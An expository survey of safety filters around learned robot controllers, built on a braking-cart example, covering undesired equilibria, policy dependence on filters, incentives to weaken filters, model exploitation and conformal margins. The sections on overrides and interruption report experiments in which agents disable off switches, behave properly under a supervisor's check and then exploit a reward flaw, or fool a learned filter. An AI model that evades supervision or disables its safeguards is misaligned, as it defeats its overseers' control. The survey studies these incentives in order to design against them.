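The smoother filter intervened more than twice as often, but earlier and more gently. Unlike the filters described so far, it has to simulate the task policy to predict the policy's proposals. The prediction only affects which safe command the filter picks, so a wrong prediction can make the motion rougher but doesn't undermine the guarantee. Chattering can undermine the guarantee, because the rapid reversals may fall outside the conditions in which engineers measured the model error bound.

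A filter can also bring a machine to a permanent stop in the wrong place. If a robot heads straight for a target behind a round pillar, the filter cancels its forward motion at the pillar's edge, and the robot stops there because its controller commands no sideways motion. Control theorists call this resting point an undesired equilibrium. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse barrier-function filters around controllers that would reach their target from anywhere without the filter. They prove that the filter can add resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, where its correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would produce. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove these points.

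Some of these points are harmless because a slight nudge moves the robot off them. Others are stable and trap every run that starts nearby, which can happen even when the safe set has a simple convex shape. Mestres and colleagues also show that a filtered system can circle forever in a limit cycle or drift away without bound. In all these cases, the robot stays in the safe set but fails its task. Adjusting the filter's parameters can rule out limit cycles for systems with two state variables and, under mild assumptions, keep the motion bounded more generally.

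In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) use optimization to remove the traps. They simulate the controller and filter together from many starting points, measure how far each run stays from the target, and adjust both the controller and two of the filter's settings to reduce that distance. The barrier function stays fixed. They tested the method on a point moving in a plane:

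- Inside a disk, the filter initially created two undesired resting points, one of them stable. After training, none appeared.
- With one round obstacle, training removed a stable trap. An unstable resting point seems to remain, which no linear controller with such a filter can avoid.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were at first three stable traps and one unstable resting point. After training, all the remaining ones were unstable, and every sampled run reached the target.

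These are small examples with linear controllers, but they bear on whether a safety envelope constrains a goal-directed agent. A stable trap stops a crude policy from reaching its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. Designers shouldn't count this as containment, because a policy trained with the filter in place can learn a way around the trap. This agrees with Oh and colleagues' result that a policy under an ideal filter can still achieve the best return possible within the safety constraints.

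### Adding a margin

An optimizing policy will still press on the boundary after the obvious remedy, which is to move the boundary. Suppose the filter treats the wall as half a metre closer than it is. From 4 m, the fastest permitted run now accelerates for about 1.87 seconds and brakes for just as long, so it still spends half its time at the limit the filter enforces.

The policy uses all the room the filter permits, but that room excludes the margin, so the cart still stays farther from real failure than it would without one. The value of h measured from the real wall never falls below 1, and the cart stops half a metre short of the wall. If its brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, it stops about 6 cm from the wall, whereas without the margin it would crash.

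Robust filters already have such a margin, set by the bound on model error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the filtered Crazyflie drone stayed well away from its limits, partly because the bound was large.

Designers can also train the policy to keep a margin from the boundary. Liu and colleagues retrained their policies while an attack falsified the observations to cause as much harm as possible. The car's reward without an attack fell by about 10%, from 561 to 506, and its safety-violation score under the same attack fell from 184 to nearly zero. On a task that rewarded driving in a circle partly outside the permitted area, similar training reduced the reward by about 40%. A margin learned this way may disappear with the next round of training, whereas one built into the filter applies to any policy.

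A margin makes the cart less useful, because a cart that must stay half a metre from the wall can never unload anything there. The margin also covers only errors up to a certain size, and an optimizing policy adds no slack of its own. A clumsy policy might brake early on most runs and stop a metre from the wall, so an unexpected loss of braking power would rarely matter. After more training, the cart would stop at the enforced boundary on every run, and the same fault would use up part of the margin each time. A long safe record under the clumsy policy is therefore weak evidence that the margin is large enough for the better-trained policy.

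## What a policy learns about its own filter

The containment argument assumes that the machine executes the filter's command and that the agent cannot change this. A policy trained behind a filter adapts to it, and some adaptations make this assumption riskier than others. A policy depends on its filter if it would crash or fail its task without one. It cooperates with the filter if it proposes commands that the filter rarely has to change. It has a reason to change the filter if it would do better on its objective with a weaker one. A policy can fit more than one of these descriptions.

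### Dependence

With a perfect filter, a policy that always accelerates the cart from 4 m away earns the highest possible reward for early arrival, but without the filter it crashes at 2.8 m/s. Training with the filter cannot correct this, because at the boundary the filter replaces every proposed acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² with full braking. The policy therefore gets the same motion and the same reward whether or not it proposes to brake.

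Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out, among other things, how often agents come to depend on the filter. They combined two learning algorithms, four filter designs and three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each setting. They then ran every final policy 100 times with the filter and without it. In the docking tasks, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls with distance, much like the cart's.

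The success rates below are for one algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and a filter that checks each command by simulating its backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in a plane | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in a plane | Yes | 73% | 46% |
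| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Even in the settings with large average drops, some seeds produced policies that managed without it. Penalizing overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out, and they left the effect of the penalty's size for later work. A filter that switches to the backup controller at a precomputed boundary worked best for training policies that did not depend on it, probably because it intervenes only at the last moment and so lets the agent explore more.

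A later experiment found a bigger effect on a simpler task. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent to cross a plane to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. One version had only the ordinary task reward, which includes a penalty for collisions. Others added a barrier-function filter during training, an extra reward term, or both. The extra term penalized proposed commands that broke the barrier condition or differed from the filter's corrected command. The team tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

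| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and extra reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the filter-only policy did worse than a policy trained without one, probably because the ordinary policy lost reward whenever it crashed in training, while the filter kept the other from crashing and so from receiving that penalty. The results don't include the spread across training seeds, which is a real gap because the seed had a large effect on Hamilton and colleagues' results.

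Yang and colleagues want policies that can run without a filter. They used the combined training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. With no filter running, the robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm steps. But in the simulated test, the combined policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it (7.3% against 1.0%). *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), which alternates training steps for performance with training steps for safety, also notes that the unfiltered policy does not have the filter's guarantee.

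A working filter keeps a dependent policy safe, so dependence alone doesn't break the premise. But it makes the policy more likely to fail when the premise is false. If a loose cable disabled the filter on one run in a thousand, the filter-only policy would fail on about 61% of those runs and the combined policy on about 7%.

### Cooperation

With a perfect filter, the cart's policy gains nothing by braking before the filter does. Braking first helps the policy only if being overridden reduces its reward. Overrides by real filters often do, because the backup controller may brake harder than necessary or stop the robot altogether. If every override halted the cart for three seconds, a policy trained to arrive early would learn to brake just before the boundary.

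Wu and colleagues measured how much this kind of learning helps in their game between four-legged robots. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained a filter against a simulated adversary, then trained the task policy with that filter in place. Their eight baselines were four other safe-learning methods, each tested with and without the same filter added after training. One method ended the episode at a violation, another penalized violations in the reward, and the other two used different ways to keep violations within a set limit.

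In simulation, the policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best baseline. Wu and colleagues also estimated each policy's exploitability as the win rate minus the loss rate of its strongest opponent among the tested methods. This estimate was 0.11 for the filter-trained policy and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the baselines. An opponent trained specifically to beat the filter-trained policy might do better, so 0.11 is probably an underestimate.

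Adding the filter to the baselines after training raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the method that ended training episodes at a violation from 68.1% to 46.0%, without making it safer.

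Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often intervenes and disrupts their play. This is plausible, but they report no override counts. Some of the filter-trained policy's advantage may also have come from better practice. It learned feints and sudden turns earlier, which the team attributes to the filter preventing failures in training. The drop from 68.1% to 46.0% is clearer evidence of a mismatch, because both figures come from the same policies, with and without the filter. The filter also failed to prevent safety violations in 10% of the filter-trained policy's games in the symmetric version.

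Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, examined how a filter's overrides changed during training. In their simulation, a car drifts along a curved path. The task policy chooses the curvature for the car to follow and estimates the road's friction, and a predictive filter corrects the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path. Early in training, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far that the episode ended. The corrections shrank as training went on. Zhou and colleagues show this in three example episodes but do not count overrides throughout training.

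It is hard to tell whether the filter taught the policy to stay near the path, because the reward also penalizes errors beyond the same 1.5 m limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could drop the filter after enough training when computing time is short, but they report no test of the trained policy without it. The filter-only result of Yang and colleagues makes such a test essential.

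A policy that gets more reward when it avoids overrides can avoid them by proposing safe commands or by making the filter less likely to intervene. Only safe proposals could help in these experiments, because the policy's commands could not alter the filter. On a machine where they could, a penalty for overrides would make the policy depend less on the filter but would also increase the reward for weakening it.

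### Which algorithms take overrides into account

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies which learning algorithms adapt to overrides and which ignore them. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), to the standard model. This is the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when the policy is π. Without a filter, it equals the policy's probability of choosing a. A safety filter shifts probability from unsafe actions to safe ones. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

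Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid triggering an override at the current step. Despite the name, the second definition includes harmless cooperation, such as a cart braking before the filter forces it to.

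The incentives depend on what the algorithm computes. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, by solving

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

This equation omits P_A and assumes that the machine will carry out the best next action, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the machine actually carried out, so it accounts for future overrides but not the present one. Evolution strategies try many variants of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so they respond to anything that affects reward.

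Langlois and Everitt confirmed these differences in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent chooses to do a task either in a simulation or for real. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In another world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch.

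| Algorithm | Policy learned in the supervised task | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task and tries to exploit the flaw everywhere; the supervisor aborts | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Does the task properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw for real | Yes |

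In the supervised task, all 100 training runs of a given algorithm produced the same policy. Evolution strategies received the most reward by passing the supervisor's check and then exploiting a flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because it fails openly and so alerts the supervisor to the flaw. The drawback is that Q-learning ignores other changes to its actions as well as overrides. In a third world, it took a small reward for drinking whisky even though this made its later actions partly random.

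These results hold when the algorithm records the action the machine carried out. If it records the proposed action instead, each override becomes part of the environment's response, and even Q-learning learns to account for it. Training behind a filter commonly works this way, as in the filtered decision process in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* and the training methods of Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. *Discovering Agents* (2022) similarly observes that an agent in the modified-action model will generally do worse if it ignores how the overrides work.

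### Making an agent indifferent to interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had already proposed indifference to overrides as a design goal. It describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

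Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions can fail this test. In their example, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can follow a route that earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2, or one that earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. If the chance of interruption on the better route is at least 50%, that route's value falls to 1.75 or less, so the agent takes the other route, where nobody interrupts it. This is harmless, but the same calculation could lead an agent to disable the interruption mechanism if it were able to.

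Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Some interruptions must therefore fail to take effect during training, although the probability that an interruption takes effect can approach one. The convergence proofs of Langlois and Everitt have a similar requirement. A safety filter that always works violates this requirement because it blocks the same unsafe actions every time. If the cart never accelerates fully at the boundary, a Q-learning algorithm that records only executed actions has no data on whether doing so is good or bad. Designers could let some unsafe actions through in a simulator, but not on the real machine.

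Indifference to the filter also makes sense only if the reward is right. If the policy is rewarded only for arriving early and ignores the filter, it will keep proposing full acceleration and depend completely on the filter to brake. If the penalty for crashing is large enough, an indifferent policy will learn to brake by itself.

### When an agent gains from a weaker filter

An agent has an incentive to interfere with its filter if some action available to it weakens the filter and its objective gains from this. Let V_on be the best return it can get with the filter intact, V_off the best with the filter weakened, and c the cost of weakening it. The objective gains if

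V_off − c > V_on.

Starting 4 m from the wall, the fastest trip takes 4 seconds with the filter and about 2.83 without it. If the objective is only to arrive early, a switch that disables the filter is worth using as long as using it takes less than about 1.17 seconds. If the objective is to stop at a marker 1 m from the wall, the best trip takes about 3.46 seconds either way, so even a small delay removes the incentive. A policy that always accelerates relies on the filter to prevent crashes, so if crashes carry a large penalty, it would lose reward by disabling the filter and has a reason to keep it working.

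A harmless objective can also give a policy an incentive to interfere with its filter. A cart rewarded for unloading at the wall gets no reward if the filter keeps it half a metre away, but without the filter it could stop gently at the wall and get the full reward. With a perfect filter, V_off exceeds V_on only if the best unfiltered behaviour leaves the safe set. Designers can therefore remove some incentives to interfere by making the filter less restrictive, although a margin may be necessary for other reasons.

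A policy with an incentive to weaken its filter won't necessarily do so. A policy trained by trial and error has to come across an action that weakens the filter during training and get more reward by using it. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. A planning agent might not need that experience if its model of the world includes the filter. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their software agents had acted outside the limits set for their tests, but these reports aren't evidence about robots.

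### Keeping the filter out of reach

Engineers can take away the action that weakens the filter by running the filter on its own processor with its own power supply. The policy's computer can send proposed commands to the filter but can't write to its memory, and all commands to the motors must pass through the filter's processor. This removes the incentive to weaken the filter whatever the agent's objective is, so engineers don't need to know what the policy has learned.

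Mechanical limits offer stronger protection because they need no computation. Suppose a governor on the cart's motor caps its speed at 1 m/s, and a half-metre buffer in front of the wall slows it at 1 m/s² even with the motor pushing. The cart then stops safely whatever the policy or the filter's software does. The trip from 4 m away takes 5 seconds instead of 4, and the speed cap applies along the whole track, even where the cart could safely go faster.

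Separation works only if the designers have found every route from the policy to the filter, including physical ones. A robot arm with no electronic access to its filter may still be able to reach the cabinet that houses the filter. If the designers add contact with the cabinet to the failure set, the filter will then protect its own hardware. But they have to think of the route first, and the filter has to track the relevant quantities.

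A policy can also influence its filter during training. Zhang and colleagues train their filter alongside the task policy, using stored experience that changes as the policy changes, so the policy affects what the filter learns even though it cannot edit the filter directly. To reduce the risk that the filter forgets dangerous situations, they keep earlier unsafe and near-boundary experience in the data. Wu and colleagues avoid this influence by training the filter first and keeping it fixed while the task policy learns.

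People who maintain the machine need write access to the filter, or at least the ability to replace it. If a policy triggers many unnecessary stops, its operators may loosen the filter's settings, even if the policy has no goal involving the filter. Electronically separating the filter from the policy can't prevent that. It also can't protect a filter that relies on the same sensors as the policy if the policy's movements can affect what those sensors detect.

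## Model errors that an optimizing policy finds

Even a filter that no policy can tamper with depends on its model of the machine. The guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within the assumed bound in every state the policy can reach, but testing usually shows only that errors were small in the states visited so far. Training a policy to earn more reward changes which states it visits.

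### A wet strip on the floor

Suppose a hundred parallel lanes lead across a floor to the wall, and one of them is wet. The cart can brake at 1 m/s² on the dry lanes and 0.8 m/s² on the wet one. The designers don't know about the wet lane, so they set their filter to use 1 m/s² for every lane.

A policy that picks lanes at random uses the wet one about once in a hundred runs, and a hundred test runs have about a 37% chance of missing it. Averaged over many random runs, the error in the braking figure is 0.002 m/s². Suppose the designers instead train a policy to arrive early, and the fastest route uses the wet lane. The policy then crosses the wet strip on every run, at the boundary of the safe set, where the fastest runs are. From 2 m away at 2 m/s, the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s despite full braking, just as it did with worn brakes. The average error is now 0.2 m/s², a hundred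 times the average under the random policy, although the floor and the model are unchanged.

Gentle tests can miss the problem even in the right lane. A cart moving at 1.5 m/s toward a wall 2 m away needs about 1.4 m to stop on the wet surface, so it never touches the wall.

A filter built for braking at 0.8 m/s² prevents the crash by limiting v² to 1.6d, which lowers the speed limit at 2 m from 2 m/s to about 1.8 m/s. The fastest trip from 4 m then takes about 4.24 seconds instead of 4, on the dry lanes as well as the wet one. The delay is small, but the designers have to know the wet lane's braking rate to build the filter. If spilled oil cut braking to 0.5 m/s², a cart travelling at the new limit 2 m from the wall would hit it at about 1.1 m/s.

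The policy in this example has a reason to be in that lane but isn't searching for the error. A policy that trains or plans inside the faulty model also has an incentive to go wherever the model is too optimistic, because its plans look better there than they really are. If the filter uses the same model, it will approve those plans.

### How often policies exploit their models

Researchers call this second effect model exploitation. Singh studied it in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), using a neural network that replaces a physics simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. Each time the policy trains, the network runs on its own predictions for 100 steps, or two seconds. Singh trained policies inside 33 versions of the network and tested them in a conventional physics simulation.

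Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still in the physics simulation. Those simulators were trained on 200 seconds of recorded walking that included no falls, so a filter that used one of them to look ahead might have passed commands that led to falls.

Making the simulator more accurate did not reliably help. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the original developers' network, which produces walking policies. All 18 predicted the test physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced failing policies. The audit covered one robot with one gait, used no hardware, and trained its from-scratch simulators on about 0.1% as much data as the original developers report using. It is therefore weak evidence about how often a well-funded team would see such failures, but good evidence that low prediction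 error on recorded data doesn't rule them out.

*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports a similar mismatch on hardware. One behaviour earned high reward in simulation, but the physical robot could not reproduce it.

However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns for a planner that optimizes its actions through a learned model. The test used a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training seeds and ten episodes per seed. The paper suggests that errors had little time to build up because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

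*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when exploitation is avoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite of their true order. The cart's model is exploitable in this sense because it ranks the wet lane above a slightly slower dry one, although the wet lane ends in a crash. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, any model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking is exploitable once the set of policies is large enough. A set that includes every small variation on some policy's action probabilities is large enough.

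This theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that the difference between the two policies is large or that a training algorithm will find them. The paper also derives a more hopeful result, a planning horizon within which an inaccurate model cannot misrank policies by more than a chosen amount. That fits the explanation *Dream-MPC* gives for its small errors. But a safety filter can't always use a short horizon, because its predictions have to extend until the machine has stopped.

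### Designing for the worst case

A robust filter's guarantee holds however often an error within its bound occurs, so a policy that encounters the wet strip on every run is no more dangerous than one that encounters it once. The main drawback is that loose or uncertain bounds often make such filters overly conservative, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*.

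In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) build a robust filter by simulating the fallback policy under many possible disturbances and taking the worst result. Engineers can change the assumed disturbances without retraining anything. The team treated model errors as disturbances and found that this filter protected a real quadcopter better than a version that ignored them. The filter may miss the worst disturbance because it checks only a sample.

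A fixed limit on each disturbance can poorly describe brief but violent ones, such as a gust or a shove, so Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total effort instead. For each state, they define a potential J as the least total effort a disturbance would need to cause a failure while the fallback policy is in control. The filter passes the task policy's commands while J is above a chosen budget D, and otherwise hands over to the fallback. They prove that a system starting with J of at least D cannot fail under any disturbance whose total effort stays below D. If it did fail, there would be a last moment at which J equalled D. The fallback would be in control from then on, and causing the failure would take at least D of further effort, which is more than the disturbance's total.

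On the cart, let the fallback be full braking and let effort be the total speed a disturbance adds. The cheapest way to cause a crash is a single early shove, because speed gained early carries the cart further. The shove has to bring the cart's speed up to √(2d), so

J = √(2d) − v.

A cart that brakes from 1.6 m/s on the wet strip loses 0.2 m/s² of deceleration for two seconds, or 0.4 m/s in total. A budget of just over 0.4 m/s covers this loss and lowers the speed limit at 2 m to just under 1.6 m/s. This limit is stricter than the 1.8 m/s allowed by the filter built for 0.8 m/s², but the budget also protects against a sudden shove that adds 0.4 m/s, which the other filter does not.

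For robots too complex for such a formula, So and colleagues alternately train two neural networks. An adversary learns to find the smallest disturbance that causes a failure, and the fallback policy learns to withstand larger ones. This exposes weaknesses before the task policy encounters them. The adversary can search only through the disturbances the designers give it, so if it could only move other robots, it would not find failures caused by a wet floor.

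In one simulated test, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that usually moved at 0.9 m/s, while an adversary briefly pushed agents towards it. The new filter balanced avoiding collisions and finishing better than every alternative tested. Filters trained with small fixed bounds gave too little protection, and those trained with large ones stopped the robot from making progress. The new filter also had the best safety rate when a real four-legged robot had to avoid a drone that turned towards it at random. However, So and colleagues state that their guarantees don't automatically extend to the learned approximation of J. The task controllers in these tests weren't trained against the filter, so the results don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit errors in that approximation.

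### Avoiding what the model does not know

Another approach is to keep the machine away from states where the model's uncertainty is high. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes one such filter, UNISafe, which sets an uncertainty threshold before deployment and adds every state above it to the failure set. If the cart had no data from the wet lane, such a filter could keep the cart out altogether, even though it could drive there safely at a lower speed. Huriot and colleagues likewise criticize the method because it can exclude unfamiliar states that are safe.

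It also assumes that the model's uncertainty is high wherever its predictions are wrong. Singh's audit tested the usual measure of uncertainty, which is disagreement among several networks. Disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A good ranking may be enough if engineers set the threshold using real errors. However, these figures come from recorded walking. A policy that earns more reward where the networks make the same error would tend to move towards the states that the threshold fails to exclude.

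### Statistical margins and self-selected tests

Conformal prediction sets the margin from test data instead. Engineers run the machine many times, record the largest model error on each run, and choose a margin that covers, say, 95% of the runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the tests, its model error has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin.

That condition fails for the cart. About 990 of 1,000 runs on random lanes have no error, so the margin that covers 95% of the runs is zero. The guarantee is correct for random lanes, but once the trained policy uses the wet lane every time, every run exceeds the margin.

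The filter can break the condition too, because it changes where the machine goes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The state is a single number x that must not fall below zero. In the model, a positive command raises x, but in reality it lowers x. During testing, a constant negative command raises x on every run, so every run is safe. The engineers compute a margin from these runs and add a filter. The filter relies on the model, so it replaces the harmless negative command with a positive one. With the paper's settings, x then falls below zero on every run, even though the engineers calculated the margin correctly. A model that gets the direction of a command wrong is an extreme case, chosen for clarity.

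Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also propose a fix. After each batch of runs, they recompute the margin and add an allowance for how much the next policy differs from the current one. With high confidence, a chosen share of the next policy's runs will then be safe. The proof assumes that small changes in state and command have small effects, that starting states keep coming from the same distribution, and that someone can bound how strongly a policy change affects the error. In their formula, this effect grows exponentially with the length of a run. An abrupt edge between dry and wet floor violates the first assumption. For a change as large as switching from random lanes to the wet one, the allowance would have to cover the full loss of braking, so the designers would again need a worst-case bound.

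Huriot and colleagues propose adaptive conformal filtering, which adjusts the margin while the machine runs. A neural network estimates the safety of each proposed action. One step later, the filter compares that estimate with a new one based on what happened. If the estimates have been too optimistic, the filter requires a larger margin before it lets the task policy act.

The team compared this with a fixed threshold in two tasks. In the first, a simulated car steers past two obstacles in runs of about 600 steps. The second is a Safety Gymnasium car task with runs of 1,000 steps.

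| Average unsafe steps per run | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering car, random errors in speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety Gymnasium car | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 to 54.1, depending on the target error rate |

The adaptive threshold clearly helped, but these counts are of steps the learned network classified as unsafe, not of collisions. On the Safety Gymnasium task, both filters also cut the goals reached per run from about six to about one. Huriot and colleagues attribute the network's errors on this task to a change in the states visited, since the network was trained on data from the unfiltered policy.

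The adaptive method guarantees that, over a long enough run, the share of steps where the estimate is overoptimistic by more than the margin approaches the target rate. The proof doesn't assume that later states resemble earlier ones, so the guarantee holds even when a policy selects its own test cases, unlike the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. But it limits only how often such errors happen, and a policy could still influence when they happen. With the settings in the steering experiment, and starting from the target rate of 20%, the update rule removes the extra margin after about 80 steps without an error. A policy could behave cautiously for that long and then take a risk once the extra margin is gone. Huriot and colleagues did not test a policy that tried this, and they describe their guarantee as soft.

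Adaptation can also come too late. When the cart enters the wet strip 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the first sign of the change is that it slows less than expected, and by then no command can prevent the crash. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026), designed partly for sudden changes in road friction, has a similar limit. It compares several models by how well each predicted the last few steps, so it needs some steps on the new surface before it can choose the right one.

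### Losing the fallback

The containment argument also assumes a fallback policy that works when the system starts, but the guarantee lasts only as long as the fallback keeps working. Suppose the cart is 2 m from the wall at 1.9 m/s when half its braking power fails. It now needs 3.6 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even if a monitor detects the fault at once. For the cart to survive such a fault at any moment, the filter would have to assume half braking power from the start, which would limit its speed to about 1.4 m/s at that distance.

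So and colleagues tested a milder fault, motors that lagged behind their commands, in six simulated robots as they swapped places. None of the filters had been trained with this lag. The least-effort filter best balanced avoiding collisions with reaching goals. A filter trained against disturbances of a fixed size did well at moderate lags but much worse at longer ones. The researchers did not test a completely disabled actuator.

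An optimizing policy may make such faults more likely. The cart that always arrives early needs two seconds of full braking on every run, while a more cautious one seldom does, so the first will probably wear out its brakes sooner. *The Open Ant* reports similar wear in a robot that gradually weakened its feet by wearing holes in them as it learned.

The fallback can also fail even when every part works, if two safety requirements conflict. Suppose the cart carries a tall load that topples if it brakes harder than 0.7 m/s². If the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s, it must brake at about 0.9 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The cart could meet either requirement alone, but no command meets both, so control engineers would call the constraints infeasible.

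Zhao and colleagues review several remedies. The filter can relax a constraint and return to the safe set later, which makes sense for a comfort limit but not for a wall. It can also hand over to a certified backup controller, which helps only if the machine is still in a state the backup can handle. Designers can avoid the conflict by computing one safe set for both requirements. For the cart, that means keeping v² below 1.4d, which limits its speed to about 1.7 m/s at 2 m.

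### What a proof about a machine proves

A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe still depends on a model of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even with such a proof, someone has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He thinks the effort would often be better spent asking directly which dangers are likely and why. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but objects to claims that it can do much more than that.

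Other critics point to the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal methods to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Proving a physical outcome would also require accurate data on the starting conditions, which for the cart include how slippery each lane is today.

Omohundro replies to this criticism that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, which is much the same reply the Cambridge centre gave to the undecidability proof. He also argues that physicists already have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules. This is a good answer to the claim that physical systems are too complicated for any useful proof. For example, the designers could put the cart on a covered rail, where braking varies much less than on an open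 floor. But they can't tell from the laws of friction which lane is wet, so they still have to measure the floor or control its condition.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues more modestly that proofs are useful even though they hold only if their assumptions do. Engineers would start with verified basic software and add measured failure rates for sensors and mechanical parts. Simple, verified code would then restrict an unverified AI driver to the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal account of how a car must drive to avoid causing accidents. Another driver could still hit the car, but the car would cause an accident only if its equipment failed or one of the stated assumptions was false.

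Such a guarantee is worth having, because most crashes don't require an adversary. But the essay concedes that the guarantee would not stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding "devious edge cases". Much less capable systems can cause the same problem when the guarantee is based on a failure rate. If one stop in ten thousand happens on a slippery patch, that rate describes the routes drivers took when engineers collected the data, and it no longer applies once a planner finds a shortcut across the patch. A speed limit based on the most slippery surface the car could meet remains valid on any route, as long as the engineers have identified that surface correctly.

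## False sensor readings and shared failures

A speed limit that allows for the most slippery surface still depends on knowing how far away the wall is. The containment argument assumes that the filter has the true state, but a real filter has only an estimate based on sensor readings. It keeps that estimate inside the safe set, and if the estimate is wrong, the machine itself may be outside.

Suppose the cart's range sensor reads 0.3 m too far. At a reading of 2 m, the filter allows 2 m/s, but the wall is only 1.7 m away, and the cart hits it at about 0.8 m/s despite full braking. The filter's records show nothing wrong before the impact, because the calculated value of h stays at zero throughout the braking, as it does on the fastest safe run. At the moment of collision, the sensor still shows 0.3 m of free track.

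As with errors in modelled motion, the designers have to know how large the sensor error can get. If it never exceeds 0.3 m, the filter can subtract 0.3 m from every reading. At a reading of 2 m, the speed limit then falls to about 1.84 m/s, and the cart no longer hits the wall. When the sensor is accurate, the cart stops 0.3 m short of it.

### Faults, attackers and badly chosen places

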